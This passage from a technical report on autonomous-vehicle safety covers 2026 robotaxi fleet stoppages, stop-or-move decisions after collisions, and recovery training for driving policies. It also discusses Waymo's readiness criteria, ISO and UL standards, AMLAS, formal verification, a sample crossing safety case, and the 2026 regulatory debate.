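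San Francisco also asked for mandatory emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and for exercises to test them. When Waymo filed a request about its service, the CPUC's staff took the smaller step of having the company add information on keeping riders safe during disruptions, which it did in May (CPUC, 2026). In July, a member of Congress proposed federal standards meant to stop robotaxis from blocking first responders (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

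### Later stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan

After the update for power cuts, Waymo's fleet still had problems that affected many taxis at once. Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Waymo taxis ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. The mayor then asked for statewide rules on major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that in November several taxis could not get through flooded streets and caused jams, and Waymo paused its service in the city again.

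A fleet can also stop without a storm or a power cut. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, began to stall in Wuhan. Police suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global (2026), which puts the local fleet at more than 1,000 vehicles. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a police officer who said at least 100 vehicles stopped.

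Some of Baidu's taxis stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, where passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police reported no injuries, but online videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped taxis from behind, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). The taxis had reached a stable stop, but a fast road with no shoulder can be one of the most dangerous places to stop.

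### When to stop and when to keep moving

A minimal risk condition is supposed to lower the risk of a crash, but stopping doesn't always do this. Whether a car should stay where it is or pull over depends on what it might hit if it moves and what might hit it if it stays.

Suppose a car has just had a collision, and p is the probability that someone is trapped underneath. If it stays in its lane for T minutes while a remote assistant checks, the risk of another vehicle hitting it is r per minute. If both outcomes are equally harmful, pulling over is better only when

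p < rT.

On a slow city street, r might be 1 in 10,000, and a check might take two minutes. The car should then pull over only if p is below 1 in 5,000. If the car has hit something that its software treats as a person, p is almost certainly higher than that, so the car should stay still. In a live motorway lane, r might be 1 in 100, which raises the threshold to 1 in 50. If the car has a puncture and has not touched anybody, p is practically zero, and the car should leave the lane if it can.

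Cruise had planned for different degrees of failure. Exponent's report lists five states, from a harmless fault to a complete loss of the main driving system:

| State | Problem | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault | Keep working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
| 3 | Reduced driving performance | Pull over at the side of the road |
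| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually on the backup system and steer out of high-risk areas such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

This scale of mechanical faults measures how well the car can still drive. Before the October crash, the taxi was in none of these states and could have pulled over normally. It lacked reliable information about what was underneath it, which the scale does not measure.

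The scale also applies to one car at a time. Each Waymo taxi that waited for advice at a dark traffic signal was being cautious, but hundreds of these stops helped to jam the city, and some robotaxis blocked others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that clearing such a jam may require releasing certain vehicles before others, which is difficult if remote staff treat every taxi as a separate case. For example, if staff help taxis in the order they asked, the one at the front of the jam could be helped last.

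The two San Francisco cases call for opposite defaults. Waiting for a person's approval before moving again would have prevented the dragging, but requiring approval at every dark signal overloaded the remote assistants. Collisions with pedestrians are rare enough for a company to check every one. NHTSA found five in the 2,759 Cruise reports it reviewed. A fleet can encounter thousands of dark signals in one afternoon, so taxis have to handle most of them without help.

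### Training a policy to recover

Many simulations end a run at the first collision, as the racing experiment with model cars did. A policy trained this way learns to avoid collisions but gets no experience of what to do in the seconds after one.

Developers can start some training runs in a failed state, such as a car stuck across a junction, stopped at a dark signal with traffic behind it, or stationary after hitting an unidentified object. If a car needs to recover from such a state once in 100,000 trips and 1% of training runs start in one, these recoveries are 1,000 times as common in training as on the road. The reward function has to penalise moving before the car has identified what it hit, but also reward clearing a junction when the way is free. The simulator must also reproduce the sensors' blind spots. If it always gives the policy the pedestrian's true position, training will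 never expose the policy to the mistake that Cruise's software made.

Training on situations that it had reached itself helped the lane-keeping model in the *LaWanle* experiments pass many more turns. Those situations involved small steering errors, however, and a car can recover from drifting off its line much more easily than from hitting a person.

Another option is to train a separate policy for recovery. Brijen Thananjeyan, Ashwin Balakrishna and colleagues introduced this method, Recovery RL, for robots in 2020. One policy learns the task and another learns to return to safety. A third network, the safety critic, estimates the risk of each action:

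Q_risk(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗCₜ],

where Cₜ is 1 if the robot breaks a safety constraint at step t and 0 otherwise. The robot takes the task policy's action if its estimated risk is below a limit ε. Otherwise, the recovery policy takes control.

The critic first learns from recorded examples of constraint violations, so the robot doesn't have to discover every danger itself. Because the two policies are separate, no single network has to balance progress against safety. In a car, the task policy might propose pulling over after a collision. If the critic estimates a 1 in 50 chance of injuring someone and the limit is 1 in 1,000, the recovery policy would keep the brakes on.

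Recovery RL might not have prevented the Cruise dragging. If the critic had received the same information, which wrongly placed the pedestrian beside the taxi, it might have rated the pullover as safe. The critic would need training on cases in which the sensors lose track of a person just before an impact, so that it learns to assign a high risk to moving when the person's position is uncertain.

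In the slippery-road experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the car recovered from a swerve 70% of the time without a learned estimate of future danger and 100% of the time with one. If each of the ten random seeds represents one test, the difference is three failures. If the two methods were equally good, all three failures would still fall on the same method about one time in five. The result is weak evidence, and it covers only one kind of recovery, with no pedestrians or other traffic.

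### Backup planners and limits on retries

A learned recovery policy can't help if the computer running it has failed. A backup planner needs its own computer and power supply, and enough sensor data to find a place to stop. It should also work without a network connection, because a fault in a central system might otherwise disable every car's backup at once. The backup planner can be much simpler than one for normal driving. For example, it could follow a stopping path that the main planner updates several times a second, and brake if something enters that path.

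A system that tries to recover also needs a rule for when to stop trying. Suppose that half of a fleet's stuck cars face a temporary problem, such as a truck that is about to move, and each attempt to continue succeeds 80% of the time. The other half face a lasting problem that no attempt will overcome. The first attempt succeeds in 40% of all cases. If it fails, the problem is probably a lasting one, so a second attempt has a 13% chance of success, and a third, if the second fails, has a 3% chance. If each attempt carries some risk of hitting someone or blocking another lane, the car should stop trying after one or two attempts and ask for help.

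In the Cruise crash, the taxi kept trying to pull over for two seconds after its wheel had slipped. A car might reasonably try again after a wheel slips on an icy road. But straight after a collision, a slipping wheel may mean that a person is under the car, so it should not try again until somebody has checked.

A fleet needs a similar limit on sending out more taxis. If the company in the queue example stops new trips after 15 minutes and its moving taxis can park safely, about 125 taxis are waiting for help, and the assistants can clear the queue in about 12 minutes. If it stops new trips after an hour, about 310 are waiting, and clearing the queue takes half an hour. Parking is harder in practice because the taxis may have to cross more dark junctions to reach a legal space. During the San Francisco power cut, the city received most reports of stuck taxis between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo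 had suspended the service.

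## Building the safety argument: standards, readiness reviews and law

Before new driving software goes into service, someone has to decide whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. Crash records, simulated tests and recovery plans each provide part of that evidence. A safety case combines them by dividing a broad claim, such as "this taxi is acceptably safe in Phoenix", into narrower claims and linking each to evidence. Waymo has described in unusual detail how it decides whether its software is ready.

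### Waymo's twelve readiness criteria

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) list twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each candidate release.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse, and whether engineers have dealt with them |
| 2. Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how much harm could follow |
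| 3. Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a measurable test for each requirement |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | Performance in conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
| 5. Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| 6. Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded vehicles |
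| 7. Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and predicted rates of violations |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| 9. High-severity assessment | Scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each bug |
| 11. Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, with deadlines for closing the serious ones |
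| 12. Field safety | Monitoring in service, with the option of suspending it |

Some of these concern the engineers' work more than the car's driving. System safety, for example, partly measures whether the team has finished its hazard analyses.

Three levels of staff take part in the decision. Each method has an owner, who recommends a target and reports on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders turns the reports into a recommendation. A Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation and the release after it. The board also decides which conditions the software may drive in, how quickly it is rolled out across the fleet, and for how many miles in each city. It could, for instance, approve a release but exclude driving in dense fog.

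The board uses judgement to weigh the twelve results, and failing one criterion does not automatically block approval. Favarò and colleagues say that one failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past. Different people write Waymo's safety case and run the tests, and another reviewer checks the writers' work for bias, but all of them work inside the company.

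Waymo leaves out all numerical targets, saying that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. But the targets determine how strict the criteria are. If a fleet encounters pedestrians at crossings a million times a month, a target of 99.9% correct behaviour allows 1,000 failures a month, while 99.999% allows 10. Both targets would fit the published wording of the seventh criterion.

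The review can also miss faults. Waymo presumably applied these criteria to its August 2025 software, which introduced the school-bus fault. *Safe to Deploy* says that Waymo uses data from the road to confirm its predictions. If the company published the predicted crash and violation rates for each release beside the measured ones, outsiders could check how accurate the predictions are without seeing the software.

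### Five standards for a car that does not yield

Several technical standards cover parts of the same decision. A single failure, in which a driverless car drives over a crossing in front of a pedestrian, can illustrate what each standard requires of a learned planner.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a memory error that corrupts the network's weights. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) cites it as a standard based on the likelihood and severity of failures. Engineers rate a hazard from 1 to 3 for severity, 1 to 4 for how often the situation arises, and 1 to 3 for how hard it is for people to control. A total of 10 puts the hazard in the strictest class, ASIL D. Hitting a pedestrian at a crossing is usually ASIL D, because a driverless car has nobody on board to brake. The recommended hardware target for that class is less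 than one dangerous random failure per 100 million hours, which a fault-free computer easily meets even when it runs a bad driving policy.

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a fault, including those caused by reward errors and distribution shift. For example, the policy may have learned to pass behind people instead of stopping, or a dark umbrella may hide a pedestrian's outline. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, correct what they can and search for conditions they did not know about. They must also set criteria for acceptable risk, a requirement that *Risk Management Core* (2023) takes partly from this standard.

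ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to artificial intelligence. It requires safety requirements specific to the learned component, evidence about the data, and an argument that training and testing were sufficient. Its guidance on datasets fits imitation learning better than reinforcement learning, where the policy generates its own data.

ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design and testing of the whole automated driving system at Levels 3 and 4. The planner's developer would have to show that yielding still works when the planner is combined with the sensors, the fallback and any help from people outside the car.

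UL 4600 covers the safety case. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the case must address and calls for independent assessment, but it doesn't set a minimum level of driving performance. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) refers to it for setting risk targets that reflect local conditions and who bears the risk. A company can therefore follow UL 4600 and still choose a target that others consider too lax.

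### Why code coverage says little about a network

Safety engineers traditionally trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They might trace "yield to pedestrians" to one function in a hand-written planner, but in a trained network the behaviour depends on many thousands of weights that also affect everything else the car does. Engineers can still trace the requirement to a reward term, training scenarios and tests, but rewarding the policy for yielding does not guarantee that it will yield.

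Code coverage has a similar problem. Suppose a hand-written rule tells the car to yield if a pedestrian is waiting and the car can stop in time. For the most critical software, ISO 26262 recommends a strict form of coverage, which requires tests showing that each condition changes the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough to check the logic of this rule: one with both conditions true, and two with only one condition false, a different one each time.

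A neural network runs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can execute all of its code, even if the car hits a pedestrian in that test. Recording which units switch on is more informative, but a network with 300 on-off units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations, and no test set can cover them all. Code coverage remains useful for the ordinary software around the network, including a rule-based run-time check.

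### AMLAS and its adaptation to reinforcement learning

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) proposed building the safety argument while the network is being developed. Their method, from the University of York, has six stages, each producing evidence and a piece of the safety case. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted it to reinforcement learning. Their example is a simulated delivery robot that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in eight risky zones.

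Stage 1 sets out what the learned component must achieve for the whole system to be safe. The robot must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in risky zones and collide in no more than 10% of missions. (These limits suit a demonstration, not a car.)

Stage 2 turns the limits into requirements that machine-learning engineers can test. For an image classifier, a requirement might set a maximum rate of missed pedestrians. A single action of a driving policy is much harder to label as safe or unsafe, so its requirements have to cover whole sequences of actions.

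Stage 3 changes the most for reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, the developer argues that the dataset is relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In reinforcement learning, the simulator and the policy's exploration produce the data, so the developer needs the same kind of evidence for both. The simulated sensors must match the real ones, the physics must be accurate, and the scenarios must cover the conditions of use. The policy must also visit the important states often enough. A separate team writes a verification plan at this stage and keeps it from the developers.

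In Stage 4, the developers train the policy and record their choices, including the reward function. The robot earned points for getting closer to the goal, and lost 0.1 points for each step in a risky zone and 10 points for a collision. Stage 5 is independent verification, which included 250 missions that started close to the obstacle.

| Result | Limit | Developers' tests | Random starts | Starts near obstacle | Model checking |
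|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in risky zones | 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the robot failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle and that the team should return to Stage 3. The targeted tests were therefore worth running, but the results are less conclusive than they appear. With 1,000 missions, a result of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate from 57% to 63%, so the developers' tests did not show that the robot met the first limit. The shortfall near the obstacle could also be due to chance. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the tests report averages. If three-quarters of missions took 5 steps in risky zones and the rest took 47, the average would be 15.5 even though a quarter of missions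 exceeded the limit.

A policy that passed would go on to Stage 6, where engineers test it in the complete system and log its errors. For reinforcement learning, the log has to include the sequence of events before each error, since the decisive mistake may have come several seconds earlier.

The stages are also hard to separate. The reward function chosen in Stage 4 affects where the policy explores, which changes the data that Stage 3 was supposed to justify. A developer who changes a collision penalty, for example, would have to check that the policy still practises at crossings. The York researchers leave this problem for future work.

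### What formal verification can prove

The last column of the table comes from model checking, which calculates whether a mathematical model satisfies a stated property. The verification team ran 5,000 missions, grouped the robot's situations into a limited number of states and estimated the probability of moving between them. The software then checked this simplified model, not the network, so the result leaves out any behaviour that the grouping hides.

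A proof also depends on writing the property correctly, because a computer can rigorously prove a statement that isn't the one intended. The published formulas swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so read literally, they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported percentages do match what the researchers meant.

Other tools analyse the network itself. They try to prove that every input within a given range produces an acceptable output. Consider a toy network whose input x, between 0 and 2, represents the distance to a pedestrian, and whose output is an acceleration:

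a = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x + 2).

The tool must prove that a is always negative, meaning that the car brakes. The first term lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 2 and 4, so a simple bound puts a between −3 and +1. In fact a is −1 for every x in the range, but the bound is too loose to prove the property because it treats the two terms as if they could vary separately. If the tool splits the range into four equal parts, the upper bound on a in each part is −0.5, and the proof succeeds.

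Splitting requires much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Dividing the range of each of 100 inputs into four would produce about 10⁶⁰ cases. Real tools use tighter bounds and split only where necessary, but the worst-case computation still grows very quickly with the size of the network.

Useful proofs exist for small controllers. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford analysed networks for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 on-off units. They proved, for example, that dozens of these networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a specified range of situations where another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Later tools have analysed much larger image classifiers, but their proofs typically cover only tiny changes to particular images.

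If a driving policy receives a list of objects, a tool might prove that the policy never accelerates when the list contains a pedestrian on the crossing ahead and the other inputs stay within set ranges. The proof would not cover a pedestrian missing from the list. For an end-to-end network, engineers would first have to define mathematically which camera images contain a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to do that in general. Proving that the run-time check is correct is often more practical, and researchers have done this for parts of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

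### A partial safety case for yielding at crossings

Suppose a developer claims that a car with a planner trained by reinforcement learning yields to anyone who is crossing or waiting to cross at a marked crossing. The claim covers mapped streets with speed limits of up to 40 km/h when there is no snow, and the target is fewer than one failure in 10,000 encounters. Such a claim would fall mainly under Waymo's third, seventh and eighth criteria. It might rest on six subclaims.

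| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The requirement reflects traffic law and how people use crossings | Legal review and recordings of real crossings |
| The reward makes yielding the best choice | Comparison of the penalties for waiting and for failing to yield, and a search for loopholes |
| Simulated pedestrians behave realistically | Comparison with recorded pedestrians, including their response to a slowing car |
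| The policy practised enough | Number of training encounters by speed, light and obstructed view |
| The trained policy yields | Closed-loop tests that the developers have not seen, then track and road tests |
| The run-time check stops plans that do not yield | Tests with deliberately bad plans |

If the reward function deducts 0.5 points for the time lost waiting for a pedestrian, it must deduct more than 0.5 points for failing to yield, even when nobody gets hurt.

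By the rule of three, 30,000 independent encounters without a failure would support the target. But if most of them took place on dry days, they would provide little evidence about wet nights. To support the target separately for each of the eight combinations of day or night, dry or wet road, and clear or obstructed view, the developer would need 30,000 such encounters per combination, or 240,000 in total.

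The argument also depends on assumptions, each of which the developer must justify elsewhere in the safety case. At 40 km/h, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 21 metres to stop, so the perception system must report the pedestrian while the car is still at least that far from where it must stop. The brakes must also work as expected, and pedestrians must not move faster than the developer assumed, perhaps using IEEE 2846.

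In safety engineering, a defeater is an objection that would make an argument fail. One defeater here is that simulated pedestrians walk at a fixed speed whatever the car does, whereas many real people wait at the kerb until a car slows down. A policy that drives past everyone who is standing still could avoid all collisions in simulation and on the road, because the people it ignores never step out. The claim would then be false despite an excellent crash record. The Tartu policy's poor record at crosswalks suggests that this risk is real.

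To answer the objection, the developer could add pedestrians who respond to the car, score the policy on people who are waiting, and repeat the tests. If the policy still fails, the developer has to retrain it or narrow the claim, for example to say only that the car avoids hitting pedestrians at crossings.

The developer would then monitor the fleet for signs that the claim has become false and, as with school buses, should set a limit in advance. If the fleet has 50,000 encounters a week, the target allows an average of five failures, so 12 or more in a week might trigger a suspension. But the cars' own counts leave out pedestrians they never detected, so somebody also has to check how often the perception system reports a pedestrian too late to stop, by reviewing random samples of video or placing cameras beside some crossings.

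### The legal tests in late 2026

Regulators have largely accepted the safety case as a way to organise evidence, but they differ on what it must prove and who must accept it before the cars drive.

| Jurisdiction | Main test | Decision before release |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | No unreasonable risk, and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | Approval authority |
| European Union | Overall risk no higher than with manually driven vehicles in comparable services | Approval authority |
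| Britain | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | Government |
| United States (federal) | General vehicle standards, with no standard for how an automated system drives | Manufacturer certifies its own vehicles |
| California | Conditions attached to state permits | State regulators |
| China | Mandatory national standard, in the approval process in June 2026 | Government |

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two texts on automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, identifies the first as UN Regulation 185. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it binds countries that apply it under a 1958 agreement, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. The second has much the same technical content but serves as a template for countries such as the United States, China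 and Canada.

News reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) puts the date about a month away, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) lists January 2027. The later date fits the binding regulation, because the United Nations (2026) issued its formal notice on 30 July and the 1958 agreement gives governments six months to object.

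The UN rules set no numerical limits for driving performance, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* allows manufacturers to define the competent and careful driver using either a model of a reference driver or a description of good behaviour, and gives neither preference. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement while comparing their systems with quite different drivers.

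Simulation gets more specific attention, which matters for policies trained and mostly tested there. An amendment proposed in June would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A developer would have to disclose, for example, that its simulated pedestrians never respond to the car.

The European Commission already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, and Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN regulation to its regulatory framework. The EU's test concerns overall risk, while the UN's also compares the driving system with a careful driver.

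Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to improve road safety overall. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) reviews how 81 existing standards apply to unconventional vehicles, including automated ones. Federal standards mostly cover equipment and crash protection, so a car whose planner ignores pedestrians can still meet them. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace many state rules. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its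 regulations. A country that cannot adopt the UN text has to explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

California requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and public deployment. Its April 2026 rules also let police issue notices of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These notices allow the state to respond to violations that cause no crash, as it also did by restricting Waymo's freeway driving.

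China's industry ministry said the national standard would add more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). It also introduces standardised test scenarios, as 王 (2026) reports in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*. Fixed scenarios make companies' results easier to compare, but a developer can train a policy to pass them.

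### Koopman's objection to average crash rates

A fleet can have fewer crashes than human drivers and still behave in ways that few people would accept. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Koopman, UL 4600's principal author, and William Widen, a law professor, imagine a fleet that halves the number of deaths but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. They consider a lower average risk necessary but insufficient.

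They argue that an average can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another, such as from car occupants to road workers. It can also credit the software with the safety benefits of other equipment. A new car with automatic emergency braking may crash less often than the average older car, even if it would be safer with a person driving. The law also judges a driver's conduct in the particular case. A driver with a perfect 40-year record is still responsible for running a red light and hitting a pedestrian.

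In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman criticises Waymo for answering questions about its latest school-bus violation by citing its much lower rate of crashes that injure pedestrians. That rate is relevant to whether Waymo's taxis are safer overall, but it doesn't show whether they stop for school buses.

Part of Koopman and Widen's 2024 argument is now out of date. When they wrote, robotaxi companies had driven perhaps one to three million miles each, too few for a firm comparison. Waymo's record is now long enough to show a large reduction in injury crashes, including those involving pedestrians and cyclists. This answers some of the concern about transferring risk, though not for smaller groups such as road workers, and the point about conduct doesn't depend on mileage.

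Koopman also says that the comparison with humans must be made crash by crash to persuade the public. In a later reply to a reader, he concedes that this may not be the best approach on purely utilitarian grounds, but he expects society to demand it. The result also depends on which human driver is used for comparison. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* distinguishes an "average" standard, under which Waymo's taxi did well in Santa Monica, from a "professional" one, under which it should perhaps have slowed down earlier.

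A crash-by-crash test could lead to more deaths if applied too strictly. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes a year on a fleet's routes and the fleet has 20, including 5 that a careful person would have avoided. Withdrawing the fleet because of those 5 would add 80 serious crashes a year. The test is more useful for deciding what the company must fix and where its cars may not drive until then. Favarò and colleagues similarly reject a choice between average results and conduct in single events, and Waymo's criteria include both. The remaining disagreement is largely about the unpublished thresholds and who sets them.

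### Industry's reply on cost and delay

Carmakers object more to needing government approval than to the safety case itself. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most manufacturers selling cars in the United States, urged the US government to vote for the UN text but opposed requiring officials to review each safety case before release. It argues that NHTSA has no legal authority to do this and that no country has the expertise to do it at the depth the UN text describes. The draft also gave no deadline for a decision and no way to appeal.

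Delaying a software fix for review can put the public at risk. Waymo received 12 citations for passing school buses in the roughly eight weeks before it finished its first software fix. If a 60-day review had delayed that fix, there might have been about 13 more. Regulators could avoid this by letting companies install urgent repairs immediately and auditing them afterwards, while still reviewing major changes in advance. But if regulators reviewed every change only afterwards, the public would be exposed to rare faults until enough incidents revealed them.

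The Alliance also considers the comparison with a competent and careful driver too vague to measure, and a flat ban on causing collisions impossible to meet. It would use the absence of unreasonable risk as the test until researchers develop better measures. Without a threshold, that test is no easier to measure, so the change would give manufacturers more flexibility without making the test more objective.

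Some of the Alliance's objections concern particular rules, such as the draft's requirement that a car remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move. The Alliance points out that help may be far away. A rule like this would have prevented the second movement in the Cruise crash, but it could leave a damaged car in a live motorway lane.

The Alliance warns that documentation could take engineers away from safety work and burden small companies most. It gives no cost estimate, and the UN text acknowledges that it also lacks cost data, so neither side has shown whether the benefits justify the expense.

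The Alliance's concern about lawsuits is more specific to safety cases. American courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, and a good safety case records the weaknesses that engineers could not rule out. If lawyers can present these entries as admissions, engineers have a reason to leave them out. The Alliance wants legal protection for such analyses, but broad protection could also keep evidence of a known danger from people injured by it.
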